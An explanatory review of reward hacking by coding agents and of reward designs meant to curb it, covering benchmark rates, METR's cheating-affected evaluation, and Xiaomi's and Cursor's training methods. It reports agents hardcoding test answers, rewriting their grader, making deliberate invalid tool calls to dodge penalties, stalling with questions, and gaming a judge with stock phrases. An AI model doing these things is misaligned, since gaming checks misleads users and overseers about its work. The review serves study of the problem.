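Reward hacking is earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Coding agents have many opportunities to do this because they can read files and run commands in the environment where they work.

Published rates of reward hacking range from zero to more than 80%. In the *EvilGenie* benchmark (2025), three commercial agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their programs on 0% to 2.1% of clearly specified problems and 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

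*SpecBench* (2026), which covers longer tasks, found much higher rates of reward hacking. On tasks about speeding up code for graphics processors, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked the reward in 70.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 84.0%. The average on a separate set of optimization problems was 44.1%. The gap between the measured and the real score widened when agents had more steps.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a hacking rate of 0% on one benchmark and 84% on another. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and in what they count as hacking, so neither figure describes the model in general.

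It is also unclear whether newer models hack less. *EvilGenie* found a decline over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the behaviour had only moved to harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight frontier models three times each on 20 tasks and recorded suspicious behaviour on all but two of the tasks. More models tended to attempt hacks on the harder tasks. The paper concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. However, each model had only 60 runs, and by the rule of three, even 60 clean runs would be compatible with a hacking rate of up to 5%.

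Models may be more likely to hack hard tasks because honest work on them seldom earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model could alter the program that graded it. Its early attempts failed, and it stopped for a while before trying again and succeeding. This happened most readily when honest work was rarely rewarded.

Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training of its models. Before training, it removed traces of the solutions from the environments, restricted network access and had an agent search repeatedly for remaining loopholes. During training, a grader set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero. This figure of below 2% excludes hacks that the grader missed.

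### Three time horizons for one model

Hacking also makes it harder to measure a finished model's ability. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on a set of software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counted exploiting faults in the test environment and using strategies that the task did not allow as cheating.

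| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that estimate's interval is so wide. The record of a cheating attempt does not show whether the model would have solved the task honestly or failed.

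METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It thought the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Rubrics added to test results

A trainer who wants more than passing tests can have a language model grade the attempts against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Xiaomi did this in two ways. For a subset of tasks that its model often solved, an agent compared several earlier attempts and wrote criteria for both the solution and the way of working. During training, a grader used these to score each new attempt, which received the reward

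*R* = test result × solution score × behaviour score.

The test result, 0 or 1, is multiplied by the grader's scores, so a program that fails earns no reward, however good its style. The clear and obscure versions of the word function, which earn the same reward from tests alone, could now earn different rewards. If the grader gave them solution scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and gave both a behaviour score of 0.8, their rewards would be 0.72 and 0.24.

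For its other coding tasks, Xiaomi had the grader compare all attempts at the same task and rank those that passed. In the earlier training step, three of eight attempts passed and stood at +0.625 each. If the grader gives the best one a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.5, the software shares out the same total of 1.875 in those proportions. The best attempt then gets about +0.94 and the other two about +0.47 each. (In practice, Xiaomi also limits how far any number can rise and adjusts the average back to zero.)

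Xiaomi trained a smaller model with and without this ranking. Without it, the model's attempts grew so long that more and more hit the length limit, and its pass rate on a separate benchmark stopped improving steadily. With it, the pass rate kept rising until the comparison ended at step 52.

Xiaomi also inspected the code as a maintainer would. The model trained without the ranking increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks on input and added code for situations that might never arise. These changes can help a program pass unknown tests, but they make it harder to maintain. The model trained with the ranking tended to write smaller, more precise patches. This is direct evidence that a reward based on tests alone can make code worse, but Xiaomi gives no rates for these faults. The grader had also rewarded small, precise patches, so the inspection was not a fully independent test.

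*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) used a rubric to choose examples for the model to imitate. The rubric covers how the agent works, such as whether it reproduces the bug first and avoids repeating mistakes. At each stage of a task, the model proposes several ways to continue, and a grader that can see the reference patch selects the best. If the finished attempt passes the tests, it becomes a training example. The resulting model solved more SWE-bench Verified tasks than one trained on examples chosen only by tests, and it showed fewer unwanted habits.

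A rubric can also leave out what people care about, and a more accurate grader cannot correct that. Gupta and Joshi describe a study outside programming in which a strong grader applied its rubric accurately throughout training, yet judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

### Learned reward models

A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts how good an answer is, usually after training on examples that people or other models have judged. It can score qualities that no test measures, but its errors follow patterns that a model trained on its scores may learn.

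Plesner and colleagues compared training a model on real test results with training it on the predictions of a judge, a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The model scored 49% before training and 90% after training with real test results. It reached 87% with a judge of 30 billion parameters, but only 70% with one of 4 billion. A good judge evidently provided most of the benefit of real tests on these small tasks, though they ran each judge only once and the judges differed in more than size.

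In another experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of such a phrase.

There is little evidence on judges of code quality in particular. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, mentions a project that trained reward models to score readability and maintainability. The review found no well-documented study that used such a model as a reward and then measured these qualities independently. It also warns that a judge may simply prefer code of a certain length, which none of the studies it found controlled for.

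### Rewards for security and code quality

Trainers can add attacks to the tests and reward a program only if it passes both the functional tests and the attacks. LSCBench's rates of 16% to 25% for passing both suggest that current models would already earn this reward often enough to learn from it. But someone would have to write attack tests for thousands of tasks, so researchers often use automatic judges of security instead.

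In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), tests provide 60% of the reward and a code scanner the other 40%. In the pilot evaluation, the scanner found no problems in any model's programs, so its part of the reward made no difference. The programs may have been secure, or may have had faults the scanner doesn't check for.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) replaces the scanner with a learned model that detects vulnerabilities. Because an empty program would score as perfectly safe, the system penalizes large changes in length and gives the full security reward only to code that keeps the structure of what the code-generating model wrote before this training.

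*Beyond Passing Tests* describes a system whose developers found that rewarding quality alone led the model to produce empty code or comments. In their experiments, rewarding quality but not function made the code safer but less likely to work. The review also cites a project that repeatedly revised programs to make them more secure. The revised programs were overengineered, and training on them made the models less useful.

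Xiaomi used a more exact security reward for a different skill, reproducing known vulnerabilities. The agent had to find an input that triggered a particular bug from OSS-Fuzz, and it earned the reward only if the program crashed in the right place with the right type of error. Otherwise, it could have earned the reward with any of the many other crashes possible in a large C program. Scores on Xiaomi's own security benchmark rose during training, but an agent that learns to find vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily avoid them in its own code.

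Trainers can score code quality by deducting points for warnings from a tool that examines the source code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward based on pylint's warnings about problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and unused variables. The reward applies only to code with valid syntax, because pylint is unreliable on other code. Such a penalty gives a graded score even to programs that fail every test.

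It also lets models gain points easily by writing shorter programs, which usually trigger fewer warnings. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment in which such penalties, used alone, made small models write shorter code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends rewarding secondary goals only when the program works, as Xiaomi's formula does. Even then, better scores may not mean more maintainable code, as with the style instructions in SlopCodeBench.

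### Feedback from users

The company behind the code editor Cursor also trains models on what its users do. For a model that suggests the next edit, it bases the reward on whether the user accepts the suggestion. The method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update the company has to release the new version and collect users' reactions before it can continue training.

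Cursor has since applied the idea to Composer, its coding agent. According to a summary by daily.dev, it can release a new version every five hours. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and both measures are close to what the training rewarded, so they are weak evidence of better code. Users may also keep an edit because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it.

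Cursor describes two ways Composer gamed the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. This second habit is harder to correct, because a good engineer also asks questions when a request is unclear.

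Cursor has also trained Composer on style more directly. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company rewarded Composer 2.5 for brevity and elegance as well as success. Cursor also inserts a written hint at the point where the model made a mistake, then trains the model to respond as it would with the hint. The company used this method for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style.

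### Whether the skill carries over

If learning to pass tests also made models better at everything else in software, most of these additional rewards would be unnecessary. That improvement is plausible because a model must understand unfamiliar code, anticipate unusual inputs and avoid breaking other functions to pass hidden tests reliably, and it needs the same abilities to write secure and maintainable code. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, adds that a model trained on checkable tasks can learn to devise its own checks. If a request comes without tests, the model can write some from the description and use them to guide its work, though they will be weaker than the ones used in training.

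Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to manage coding from start to finish within one or two years. He was less certain about tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel. This places coding as a whole among the verifiable tasks, which Timbs disputes.

The opposing view is that models improve at what trainers score and may stay the same or get worse at other things. For example, training will favour an insecure shortcut if it passes the tests slightly more often than a safe method.

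Some findings fit the first view. In METR's blind review, Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. On LSCBench, a one-sentence reminder about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate, so the model already had skill it was not using. But the developers of these models may have trained them directly on quality or security, as Xiaomi and Cursor did with theirs. An improvement in a commercial model is not evidence that training on tests alone produced it.

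Other findings fit the second view better. Models that wrote working code more often on LSCBench were not consistently better at making it secure, and agents with similar pass rates in SlopCodeBench differed widely in erosion. Xiaomi made a more direct comparison by training the same model with and without a grader for quality. The code became harder to maintain when training rewarded only passing tests.

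Cheating learned in training can carry over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models in a small artificial environment where cheating was possible, then gave them ordinary programming tasks. All the models cheated more than they had before the training. In the worst case, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were confirmed to be cheating.

The two views are partly compatible, because being able to write good code is different from doing so without being asked. Training on more tests might lead a model to add, without a reminder, the defences it can already write, but the model can't learn from tests which information a program's owner wants to keep private.

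To measure how much the gains from training on test results carry over to untested qualities, researchers could run a controlled experiment. They would train one copy of a model on test results alone, then have maintainers and security testers compare its code with the original model's without knowing which model wrote which. Xiaomi's comparison comes closest to this, but it involved one model and the company's own inspectors. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of how errors in checking affect agents on long tasks, where untested qualities matter most.
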